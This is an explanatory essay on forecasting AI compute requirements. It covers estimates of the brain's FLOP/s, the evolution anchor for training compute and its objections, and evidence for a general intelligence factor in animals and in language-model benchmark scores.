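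Neurons also release larger molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid and alter the behaviour of whole groups of cells. These signals matter, but they are slow and relatively rare. A neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of such molecules. Carlsmith expects these signals to add little to an estimate of the brain's computation that already covers trillions of spikes.

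Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies the nerve circuits of crabs and lobsters, warned against separating fast and slow processes too neatly, because they interact. Erik De Schutter, who builds detailed models of neurons, said that evolution works by adding complexity and that many common simplifications have no solid scientific basis. These objections show that a simple model's success with one circuit in the laboratory is weak evidence that it will work for a whole brain, though they don't provide a higher estimate of the computing required.

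### Whether a machine has to copy the brain's parts

A more basic objection is that brains don't do arithmetic on numbers. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) says that any figure in FLOP/s therefore requires a conversion, which is difficult because neurons are noisy and depend on their chemical surroundings. It still adopts Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and says that the question of how much computation a brain does has "no canonical answer".

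*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gets much higher figures, from 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to about 6 × 10¹⁸. One of its two calculations multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP and by 1,000 to 2,000 firings a second, the fastest a neuron could fire given the time it needs to recover between spikes. At a more realistic average of one spike a second, the same calculation gives roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The disagreement here comes mostly from whether the estimate uses the brain's maximum or normal activity.

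Carlsmith agrees that no single number of FLOP/s is equivalent to a brain, but he replies that a machine only has to perform the same tasks, and may be able to do so without imitating the brain's parts. In locusts, for example, the complicated electrical behaviour of one neuron seems to carry out a few mathematical operations that help the insect avoid collisions. A computer could do those operations directly.

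He uses a computer chip to show how misleading a count of parts can be. The V100, a chip for AI work, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand it might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

The success of today's AI supports the same reply. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes transformers, the type of network behind large language models, as surprisingly powerful and very unlike brains.

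But finding a shortcut requires either understanding what a circuit does or training a system to do the same thing by other means. That understanding may be a long way off. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, a chip that engineers already understood completely. The methods revealed interesting patterns but failed to explain how the chip processed information.

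### Three checks on the estimate

Carlsmith's functional method follows Moravec's approach of finding a machine that does the job of one part of the brain, then scaling up to the whole brain. By 2020, an efficient image-recognition network could label photographs about as accurately as people on a standard test, using 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed would take 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith supposes that fully human performance would take 100 times as much, and that recognising images uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. On these assumptions, matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

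He admits that he largely made up the two adjustments. He also doubts that the share of the brain has a clear meaning, and compares estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. More recent models of the retina give much higher estimates than Moravec's, between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰, partly because they predict the retina's spikes instead of just detecting edges and motion.

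The limit method starts from the brain's power use of 20 watts and the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. It suggests a ceiling of about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, but this depends on further arguments about how bit erasures relate to FLOP.

Carlsmith's last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Christiano roughly estimates that a V100 GPU moves data about ten times as fast as the brain over short distances and 300 times as fast over long ones. If computing power is proportional to the speed of moving data, the brain's is no more than the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A different comparison by AI Impacts gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith hasn't checked these figures closely and gives them little weight.

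Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, with less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹. The checks make an enormous error in the middle figure less likely, but several of them contain guesses that could easily have been ten or a hundred times higher. He also suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low estimates.

### Running a brain-sized system and training one

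If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, ten V100 chips, at about $10,000 each, could already have supplied it in 2020. Memory was a bigger problem, because storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would have taken roughly 3,000 to 30,000 of the same chips. The chips would also have had to exchange data fast enough to keep computing.

Those figures are for the computation needed to run a finished system. Someone first has to train the network, which means running it a vast number of times. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical forecast, points out that Carlsmith doesn't estimate how much computation it would take to train a system equivalent to a brain.

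One possible estimate of the computation needed to train a machine is the amount a person's brain performs by the age of 30. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. A machine could be trained with that amount only if it learned as efficiently as a person, and the total leaves out whatever evolution contributed before birth. If a machine needed a thousand times as much experience to learn the same things, its training would take 10²⁷ FLOP, but running it afterwards would not take any more computation.

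## Whether evolutionary history can be counted as a computing budget

Some forecasters have tried to estimate how much computation went into evolving the human brain. They argue that since natural selection produced human intelligence without planning ahead, a computer search using as much computation could produce it too.

Moravec argued from evolution that AI is feasible in the 1970s, as did the philosopher David Chalmers in 2010. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) divides such reasoning into two arguments. The first is that a blind process produced intelligence, so the problem can't be extremely hard and engineers will probably solve it by some method of their own. This requires separate evidence about how good engineers are at finding new methods. The second is that engineers could copy evolution by running evolutionary algorithms, like the one Bird and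 Layzell used on their circuits, on fast enough computers. Assessing this argument requires an estimate of how much computing evolution used.

### Cotra's estimate

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, worked out an influential figure for Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would be powerful enough to speed up world economic growth about tenfold. The evolution anchor is one of six estimates in her forecasting model, and she adds up the computation in all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans:

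FLOP = seconds since the first neurons × animals alive at any time × FLOP/s per animal

Neurons probably appeared about 600 million years ago. That is about 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which Cotra rounds to 10¹⁶. She bases the number of animals and the computation per animal on nematodes, a group of tiny worms that includes *C. elegans*. A blog post on wild animal numbers put the nematode population at 10²⁰ to 10²², and she uses 10²¹. She assumes each worm performs 10,000 FLOP/s, a little more than one operation a second for each of the roughly 7,500 synapses in *C. elegans*. The total is 10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

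Worms account for most of the sum because there are so many of them. The table compares them with people, using Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human brain and Shulman and Bostrom's figure for the human population before farming.

| Animals | Number alive | FLOP/s each | FLOP/s together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 10²¹ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| People today | 7 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| People before farming | under 10⁷ | 10¹⁵ | under 10²² |

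In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander gives the anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Cotra's own figure is 10⁴¹, so Alexander's is 10,000 times too high.

Other reasonable assumptions do give a total near 10⁴⁵ FLOP, though. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, so running 10²⁵ of them for a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, would take 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Cotra's figures imply only about 33 FLOP/s for each of a worm's 302 neurons.

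More abstract models might need 1 FLOP/s per neuron and very detailed ones about 10¹⁰, so the choice of model can change the total by ten orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need to run at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s to finish the computation in a year, although the inputs they list put the low end nearer 10³⁴. Multiplying these speeds by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives totals that can be compared with Cotra's.

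### The cost of simulating a world

Most objections to the sum come from forecasters and philosophers, who draw on facts from biology. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, raises one in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022). Cotra counts only the computation inside brains, but anyone who reran evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings, because a neuron's activity depends on what the animal sees and touches. Even AlphaGo, the program that beat top players at Go, needed a simulated board to train on.

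This objection raises the estimate, but nobody knows by how much. Sempere estimates that the computer game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s to run, as much as 50 million of Cotra's worms. If all the animals could share a few such worlds, the extra computing would be negligible. If every thousand worms needed their own world, the worlds would take 50,000 times as much computing as the brains. A simulation of the whole Earth would take far more. Misha Yagudin, one of Sempere's reviewers, told him that an environment that takes ten times as much computing as the brains would make Cotra's calculation a mistake, and one that takes 10¹⁰ times as much would make it "a disaster".

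Shulman and Bostrom had considered this problem ten years earlier and thought it manageable. Evolution took place in a realistic world that did not have to be computed, but they doubted that a copy of nature is the best place to breed intelligence. An artificial world could test abstract reasoning directly, and a short test might take less computing than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life. Using real robots would avoid the computing needed for simulation, but the robots would have to live and reproduce in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution could take millions of years.

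Cotra gives two other reasons her figure may be too low. She leaves out whatever came before true neurons. And for early animals with very few neurons, an adequate simulation might have to include their DNA, which could take more computing than simulating their nervous systems.

### Selection for other things

Intelligence was not a goal of evolution, and much of natural selection acted on other abilities, such as digesting food, resisting parasites and finding mates. The disadvantages of a large brain can also outweigh its advantages, especially in a very dangerous place, where an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr pointed out that millions of species "get along fine without high intelligence".

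An engineer could avoid much of this waste, so the objection lowers the estimate. Shulman and Bostrom note that computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. Engineers could also stop testing changes that have always proved fatal, and set gradually harder problems. Cotra adds that the number of animals depends on how many the environment can feed, which is probably far more than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, because a clever animal can die by bad luck.

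Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, a range so wide that it is of very little use to forecasters. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's total to 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single modern chip can perform in minutes.

### How much selection can store in a genome

Population geneticists study a different limit, which is how much information selection can add to DNA. Zador calculated that the human genome could hold at most 6 × 10⁹ bits. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) think it probably holds far less, because much of the sequence is to some degree random.

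They define genetic information as the difference that selection makes to what would have evolved by chance. If selection fixes the letter at *n* places and leaves the rest random, it has stored 2*n* bits, because each place has four possible letters. They prove a limit on how fast this information can build up:

bits gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

*N* is the size of the population. *k* is 1 for asexual organisms, and 2 for sexual organisms if selection acts on both parents. *C* is the expected cost of selection, which measures how much individuals differ in fitness. It is limited because an animal can't have fewer than zero offspring or more than its body can produce.

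Suppose a sexual species has 10,000 members and *C* is 0.001 bits. The species can gain at most 2 × 10,000 × 0.001 = 20 bits per generation, so it would need at least 300 million generations to gain 6 × 10⁹ bits. A larger population or stronger selection would raise the limit. Mutation also keeps damaging the information selection has already stored, so some selection goes into maintaining it.

We can't work out how much computing evolution needed from the size of the human genome, because a short answer can still be hard to find. A ten-digit combination contains only about 33 bits, yet guessing it takes about five billion attempts on average. If all of Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP had gone into filling the genome, each bit would have taken at least 10³¹ FLOP, but that alone doesn't show that a more efficient search was possible or that the estimate should be lower.

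Cotra also makes a separate estimate based directly on the genome's size. It assumes a machine with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10⁸. The result is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, roughly 30 million times less than the evolution anchor. She doubts that researchers could quickly design such a compact system, because they would have to match the way genes build a brain without understanding how genes do it.

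### Evolution builds on what it already has

The animals that have ever lived can't be counted as independent attempts at intelligence, because each inherits nearly everything from its parents. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, such as PAX6, which their common ancestor already had.

A search takes far fewer attempts if it keeps its earlier successes. Suppose a design needs ten improvements, each with a 1 in 100 chance per attempt. Finding them one at a time and keeping each one takes about 1,000 attempts in total, whereas getting all ten right at once takes about 10²⁰.

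Engineers can reuse networks that already work, as evolution built on existing animals, which reduces the computation they need. But the 10⁴¹ FLOP figure covers only one particular history. Shulman and Bostrom describe how an early nervous system could spread everywhere and keep out better designs, even if nothing descended from it could ever become very intelligent. If our ancestors were lucky in their first nervous system, a rerun could use the same amount of computation and never produce high intelligence.

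### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Evolution may have produced human intelligence by luck, which is a serious problem for the whole argument. Everyone who asks how hard it is to evolve intelligence lives on a planet where it evolved, which Shulman and Bostrom call an observation selection effect. They imagine two possibilities, that most planets with life produce human-level intelligence or that only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, every civilisation that looks back at its own history will find that evolution succeeded.

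The estimate could rise by any amount, depending on how rarely evolution produces intelligence. If it does so on one planet in a million, someone who wanted a good chance of evolving intelligence would have to simulate about a million planets, and Cotra's estimate would rise from 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10⁴⁷.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose someone tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of your group of observers. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and after tails only 1% are, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more observers. That makes tails 100 times as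 likely as heads before you learn your room number, so once you learn it, the two are equally likely.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will distrust such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence about biology. Under the self-sampling assumption, we can't infer from the fact that we evolved whether intelligence evolves easily, so we have to look for evidence that the selection effect can't explain.

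### Octopuses and crows

Other intelligent animals are useful evidence about how likely intelligence is to evolve, because our existence guarantees only that it evolved among our own ancestors.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories, the ability to use tools, and nervous systems that are large for their body size. The ancestors of corvids, the family that includes crows and ravens, split from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

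Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from a simple nervous system to complex learning and tool use is probably not extremely hard. Their evidence is good, but it covers only part of the evolution of intelligence. The animals that developed these abilities all inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons themselves may have evolved by luck. A crow's brain may also work in a way that can't develop much further, just as a program can beat any person at chess without being a step towards general intelligence.

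No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. That might be because the last steps are hard to evolve, or because the first species to reach that level displaces its rivals, as our ancestors may have done to other early humans.

### Mayr and Sagan on how rare intelligence is

Mayr and Sagan (1996), in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*, discussed the search for alien civilisations and argued about how likely evolution is to produce one. Mayr estimated that as many as 50 billion species have lived on Earth and noted that only one founded a civilisation. Eyes evolved scores of times, so he thought an ability that evolved only once must be either of little use to most animals or extremely hard to acquire.

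Sagan, an astronomer, replied that Mayr was in effect asking for a second human species, when aliens would only have to be the "functional equivalent" of humans, such as creatures that could build a radio telescope. There might be many routes to that ability, and even if each were unlikely, the chance that life on a planet takes one of them could be substantial.

Mayr's count makes the last stretch look harder than it is. Most of his 50 billion species were not attempts at intelligence in any useful sense, and he counts plants and fungi among the failures. He also wrote that only warm-blooded animals have any degree of intelligence, but octopuses are intelligent and cold-blooded. Sagan's reply is sound but limited, because he had no way to count the routes to intelligence.

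Mayr's two explanations also have opposite implications for AI. Engineers who select for intelligence directly could need much less computing than evolution used if high intelligence is rare because most animals don't benefit from it, but they could need much more if it is rare because it is hard to evolve.

### Whether evolution had to pass through hard steps

The timing of our arrival may also show how lucky we were. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime. He saw no reason why evolution should take about as long as a star lasts. If it usually took much less time, we would expect to live on a younger Earth. He concluded that it usually takes far longer, and that we are a rare case where it finished in time. On this view, our history included a few "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take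 longer than the time available.

Carter first proposed one or two hard steps. Later studies found that Earth will probably become uninhabitable long before the Sun burns out. This means humans evolved closer to the end of Earth's habitable period than previously thought, which allows for more hard steps. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) raised the number accordingly.

The timing of our arrival limits how many hard steps there can have been. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and has 1.1 billion left, we arrived 80% of the way through. With seven hard steps, 21% (0.8⁷) of the planets that produce intelligence would do so this early. With 50, only about 1 in 70,000 would, so our ancestors can't plausibly have been lucky at hundreds of separate points. Shulman and Bostrom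 also infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues note that few evolutionary biologists had responded to Carter. Mills and Macalady study the shared history of life and the Earth, and their co-authors are astrophysicists. They examine five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which people usually take as a sign that it was improbable.

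Mills and colleagues give two other explanations. The first group to succeed may have taken the available space and blocked later ones. Or other groups may have succeeded, then died out without leaving a trace. Plants and algae descend from an ancient cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. There are three known photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* and more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the amoebas had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

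Low oxygen could explain why humans evolved so late. People need at least 53–59% of the present oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. Carter had assumed that nothing held evolution back. Mills and colleagues say they have a testable alternative to his model but haven't disproved it.

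The economist Robin Hanson, who has developed Carter's model, replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025). He accepts that each step may have waited for the right conditions. But the steps are fairly evenly spaced, and the gaps between them are about as long as the time Earth has left. Hard steps would produce this pattern, but under the new account it looks like a coincidence. He adds that the absence of visible alien civilisations still needs an explanation.

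Hanson has a point about the spacing, but five events on one planet are too few to settle the matter. The dispute also matters less for AI than for the search for aliens. Of the five candidates, only the origin of *Homo sapiens* came after nervous systems, and engineers don't have to repeat the others. If the origin of complex cells was the lucky step, for example, that luck adds nothing to the computing engineers need. Waiting for oxygen also makes little difference, since removing the 200 million years between the first neurons and modern oxygen levels would cut Cotra's total by only a third.

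### Whether 10⁴¹ FLOP is an upper bound

Forecasters often use the figure as an upper limit, as in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. Cotra is more cautious, giving about a 90% chance that a training run of this size or smaller would be enough with 2020 methods.

Rerunning evolution could take more than 10⁴¹ FLOP if the simulation needed more detailed neurons or a more compute-intensive environment, or if our evolutionary history was very lucky. No one has shown how much more. The figure is therefore not a strict upper bound, but it is a reasonable soft one for someone who thinks that simple neurons and test environments that need little compute would be enough, and that our ancestors needed no extraordinary luck after the first nervous systems evolved. Octopuses and crows support the assumption about luck, but only up to the level of a clever animal.

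The figure is much worse as an estimate of what engineers will need, because they don't have to search as evolution did. Cotra's example is AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft using about 10²³ FLOP. By her calculation, all the world's animals performed that much computation in about a hundredth of a second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. The example shows that the computation it took to evolve an ability can be a very poor guide to the computation needed to train it. It doesn't show how much computation general intelligence takes, because playing StarCraft is a narrow skill.

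## Is there one general ability? Tests on animals and AI models

AlphaStar can only play StarCraft, whereas people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Tooby and Hoel, who think of a mind as a set of specialised abilities, give this pattern less weight than people who talk about AI reaching a human "level". If one general ability underlies many skills, improving it should improve them all. Otherwise, each skill may have to be improved separately. Researchers have looked for a general ability in both animals and AI models, using much the same statistical methods.

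### How to extract a g factor

Suppose five mice take three tests and get scores from 1 to 5 on each.

| Mouse | Maze | Odours | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 5 | 13 |

Every pair of tests here has a correlation of 0.5. A correlation of 0 would mean that the two tests' scores had no linear relationship, and 1 would mean that they fell exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other.

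Researchers then use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among the mice. The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the sum's variation. The three tests all correlate equally with one another, so each gets a weight of 1/√3.

The squared distances from the average add up to 10 for each test, or 30 for all three. For the totals, they add up to 60, which the weights reduce to 60/3 = 20. The first component therefore accounts for 20/30, or 67%, of the variance. When all the tests correlate positively, psychologists treat this component as an estimate of g. Factor analysis is a similar method that first sets aside the variation specific to each test.

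If *k* tests all have the same positive correlation *r* with each other, the first component's share is:

share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

Even when *k* tests are unrelated, the first component covers 1/*k* of their variance, so covering 20% of the variance in five tests is no evidence of a general ability.

### Why a common factor may have no common cause

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern of correlated test scores, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes the pattern. Charles Spearman, who discovered the pattern in 1904, thought a kind of mental energy caused it. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that tests could correlate simply because they draw on overlapping sets of processes.

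Suppose a mind has 100 small, unrelated processes, and each test uses 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. Ten such tests would probably have no process common to all of them, yet the first component would still account for 55% of the variance.

Abilities could also start out separate and strengthen one another as an animal grows up. Or one weak process, such as attention, might limit all the others.

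*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that psychometric g also describes a group and doesn't measure how general any member is. If every member of a species could solve every problem equally well, their scores wouldn't vary and researchers would find no g factor, even though each animal would be as general as possible.

### Test batteries for mice, monkeys and pigeons

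*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) explains why biologists find general ability puzzling. Natural selection can easily favour a specialised skill, such as a bird's memory for where it stored food, because the skill reliably solves a recurring problem. A general ability may need more brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, and its benefits are less certain. Burkart and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their review that rodents and primates probably have a general ability, though they want more checks on the primate evidence.

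The best evidence comes from mice. Researchers gave them five learning tasks involving fear, avoidance, odours, a maze and navigation in water. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports that the first factor explained 38–43% of the variance in several of these experiments. By the formula above, that corresponds to an average correlation between tasks of only about 0.23 to 0.29.

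Small samples can produce such figures by chance. With random scores for 20 animals on five unrelated tests, the first component would typically explain about a third of the variance, because some tests would happen to correlate. But in one of the mouse studies that Burkart and colleagues list, which had 241 animals, the first component explained 38%, when chance would give only about a quarter.

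Other experiments checked what the general factor measures. In a study of 43 mice, it did not reflect fear, running speed or balance. In another study, researchers trained the animals' working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it), and their general factor scores rose, largely because their attention improved. This is better evidence of a shared cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed one ability and others improved with it. However, a study of 60 mice found no general factor.

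The evidence from monkeys is weaker. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins. In one task, the experimenter hid food behind the same barrier five times, then hid it behind a different one to see whether the monkey would still reach for the first. Performance on each task correlated with the general factor at between 0.25 and 0.54. Squared, these correlations mean that the factor accounted for only about 6–29% of the variance in each task.

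Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons on learning pairs of pictures, adapting when the rewarded colour changed, remembering a colour for a few seconds, and reacting quickly. Across all four tasks, they found two components of similar size, explaining 36% and 32% of the variance. They doubted the reaction-time task because it mixed decision time with movement time. When they left it out, every remaining measure contributed positively to a first component that explained about 45% of the variance.

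That result is fragile. Random scores from so few birds would give a first component nearly as large, and two of the four remaining measures came from the same memory task. The result also depends on whether the experimenter includes a test of reaction time, which shouldn't affect the structure of a pigeon's mind.

### Apes and the choice of statistics

The choice of statistical method can also affect whether a study finds a general factor. Burkart and colleagues describe a study of 99 chimpanzees in which the published results seemed to show no general factor, but the unrotated results did show one. The published results had undergone "rotation", which redistributes the variance so that each factor depends mainly on a few tests. An earlier study of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children, which sorted the tasks into categories in advance, found no single factor in either species. If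 that method missed g in the children, it may have missed it in the chimpanzees too.

Unreliable tests can also hide a real connection. In *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023) tested 43 apes every two weeks for a year and a half. Four of their five tasks measured individual differences reliably, but in the other, which involved choosing the larger quantity, about half the variation in scores was measurement error. If two tests are both that unreliable, a true correlation of 0.4 between them will appear as about 0.2.

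Bohn and colleagues found that several of the abilities they measured were stable and correlated. Their follow-up, *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, gave six tasks to 48 apes. Tasks such as reasoning about quantities correlated substantially and positively with other nonsocial tasks. Social tasks, such as following a person's attention, did not correlate with those tasks or with one another. Bohn told the Association for Psychological Science that the abilities had not clustered as researchers expect from human cognition. An ape's social skills may therefore be separate abilities, as the niche view predicts, though the sample was small.

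### An average correlation of 0.185

In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures. The average correlation was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they call relatively weak support for general intelligence. They also warn that methods for reducing many scores to a few components can give spurious results when misapplied.

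Their result is closer to the findings of the mouse studies than it seems. If five tests had an average correlation of 0.185, the first component would account for about 35% of the variance, which many researchers would report as evidence for g. But an animal's score on one test would explain only about 3% of the variance in another (0.185 squared). Measurement error probably hides part of the connection, but even if the true correlation were twice as high, most of the variation in any ability would still be specific to that ability.

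Arden and Zietsch (2017) state another objection in the title of their reply to Burkart and colleagues, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. The common factor in animals could be fairly simple. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* notes that many tests may depend on the same mechanism, such as learning to associate a signal with food. An animal that was good at this would do well on most of the tests without being better at reasoning.

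The animal evidence therefore counts against the strictest version of the niche view, in which abilities are unrelated. But it doesn't refute Tooby's claim that a mind consists of specialised programs. Banerjee and colleagues explain that a general factor describes differences between individuals, whereas specialised programs are part of the design they all share. Differences in the health of nerve cells, for example, could affect every program.

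Conversely, specialised skills can come from a general ability to learn. Burkart and colleagues point out that a skill such as chess can become fast and automatic with practice and then look like an instinct. They suggest checking whether animals with similar genes have different sets of skills, because evolved instincts should vary less than learned habits.

### One large component in benchmark scores

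The correlations among AI benchmarks are much stronger. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, which means that models tended to rank in a similar order on both. Benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, correlated nearly as strongly as benchmarks of the same kind.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of a larger set of scores. The first component covered about half the variance, and the benchmarks weighted most heavily in it, including science questions, programming and mathematics, all counted positively. The second component barely stood out from random data. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the post's author recognised this pattern as a description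 of Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

Other studies find an even larger common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the first component explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks.

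In that paper, the first component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Some of the newer models may have improved more at mathematics than at recalling facts. But the later group contained only four models, too few to show that the general factor is weakening.

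*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracted eight factors, including truthfulness, social judgement and reading long documents. It rotated the factors, which tends to break up a general factor, as it did with the chimpanzees. The number of factors therefore can't settle whether there is one general ability, because it depends partly on how researchers choose to analyse the same scores.

### Why models correlate more than mice

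The mouse studies compare individuals of one species, whereas the AI studies compare models that differ greatly in size, training and release date. Such differences can create a correlation between unrelated abilities.

Suppose four old models have the scores (20, 20), (20, 40), (40, 20) and (40, 40) on two benchmarks. A model that does well on one benchmark is no more likely to do well on the other. Four new models have the same pattern but score 40 points higher on both benchmarks. The correlation is zero within each group but 0.8 across all eight models.

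Epoch AI warns about this effect. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), which would rank in the same order on almost any test.

Animal studies show the same effect when they compare species instead of individuals. Burkart and colleagues describe an analysis of 62 primate species that used reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and foraging for hidden food. A single factor accounted for 65% of the variance. The table gives this and other results as rough average correlations, calculated with the formula for equally correlated tests.

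| What the study compared | Tests | First factor's share | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 mice | 5 | 38% | 0.2 |
| 62 primate species | 5 | 65% | 0.6 |
| 156 language models | 10 | 75% | 0.7 |
| 19 language models | 5 | 90% | 0.9 |

The AI results look more like a comparison between species, such as lemurs and chimpanzees, than one between individual mice. Models' scores on different tests can also correlate for reasons that don't apply to animals. Developers train models on overlapping text and try to do well on the benchmarks they know others will use to judge the models.

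Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in model scores mostly reflects model size, meaning the number of adjustable connection strengths. Kearns used results from a public leaderboard to build a statistical model that treats size separately. It removed the dominant factor and fitted the scores better than ordinary factor analysis. By contrast, *From Benchmarks to Skills* reports that extra size helped little with seven of its eight skills and that the match between a model's training and the skill mattered more.

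Even if Kearns is right, size is more than a variable to control for. If making a model larger improves it at nearly everything, developers have a general way to improve models, whatever the reason it works. The general factor across primate species also correlates with brain size, and biologists don't usually dismiss the factor for that reason.

### "Deep" and "contingent" generality

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities.

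The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer tasks, and this did not make its 2024 and 2025 models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries is stronger evidence. But that is also ambiguous, because a company might buy specialised material and then find that it helps with other tasks too.

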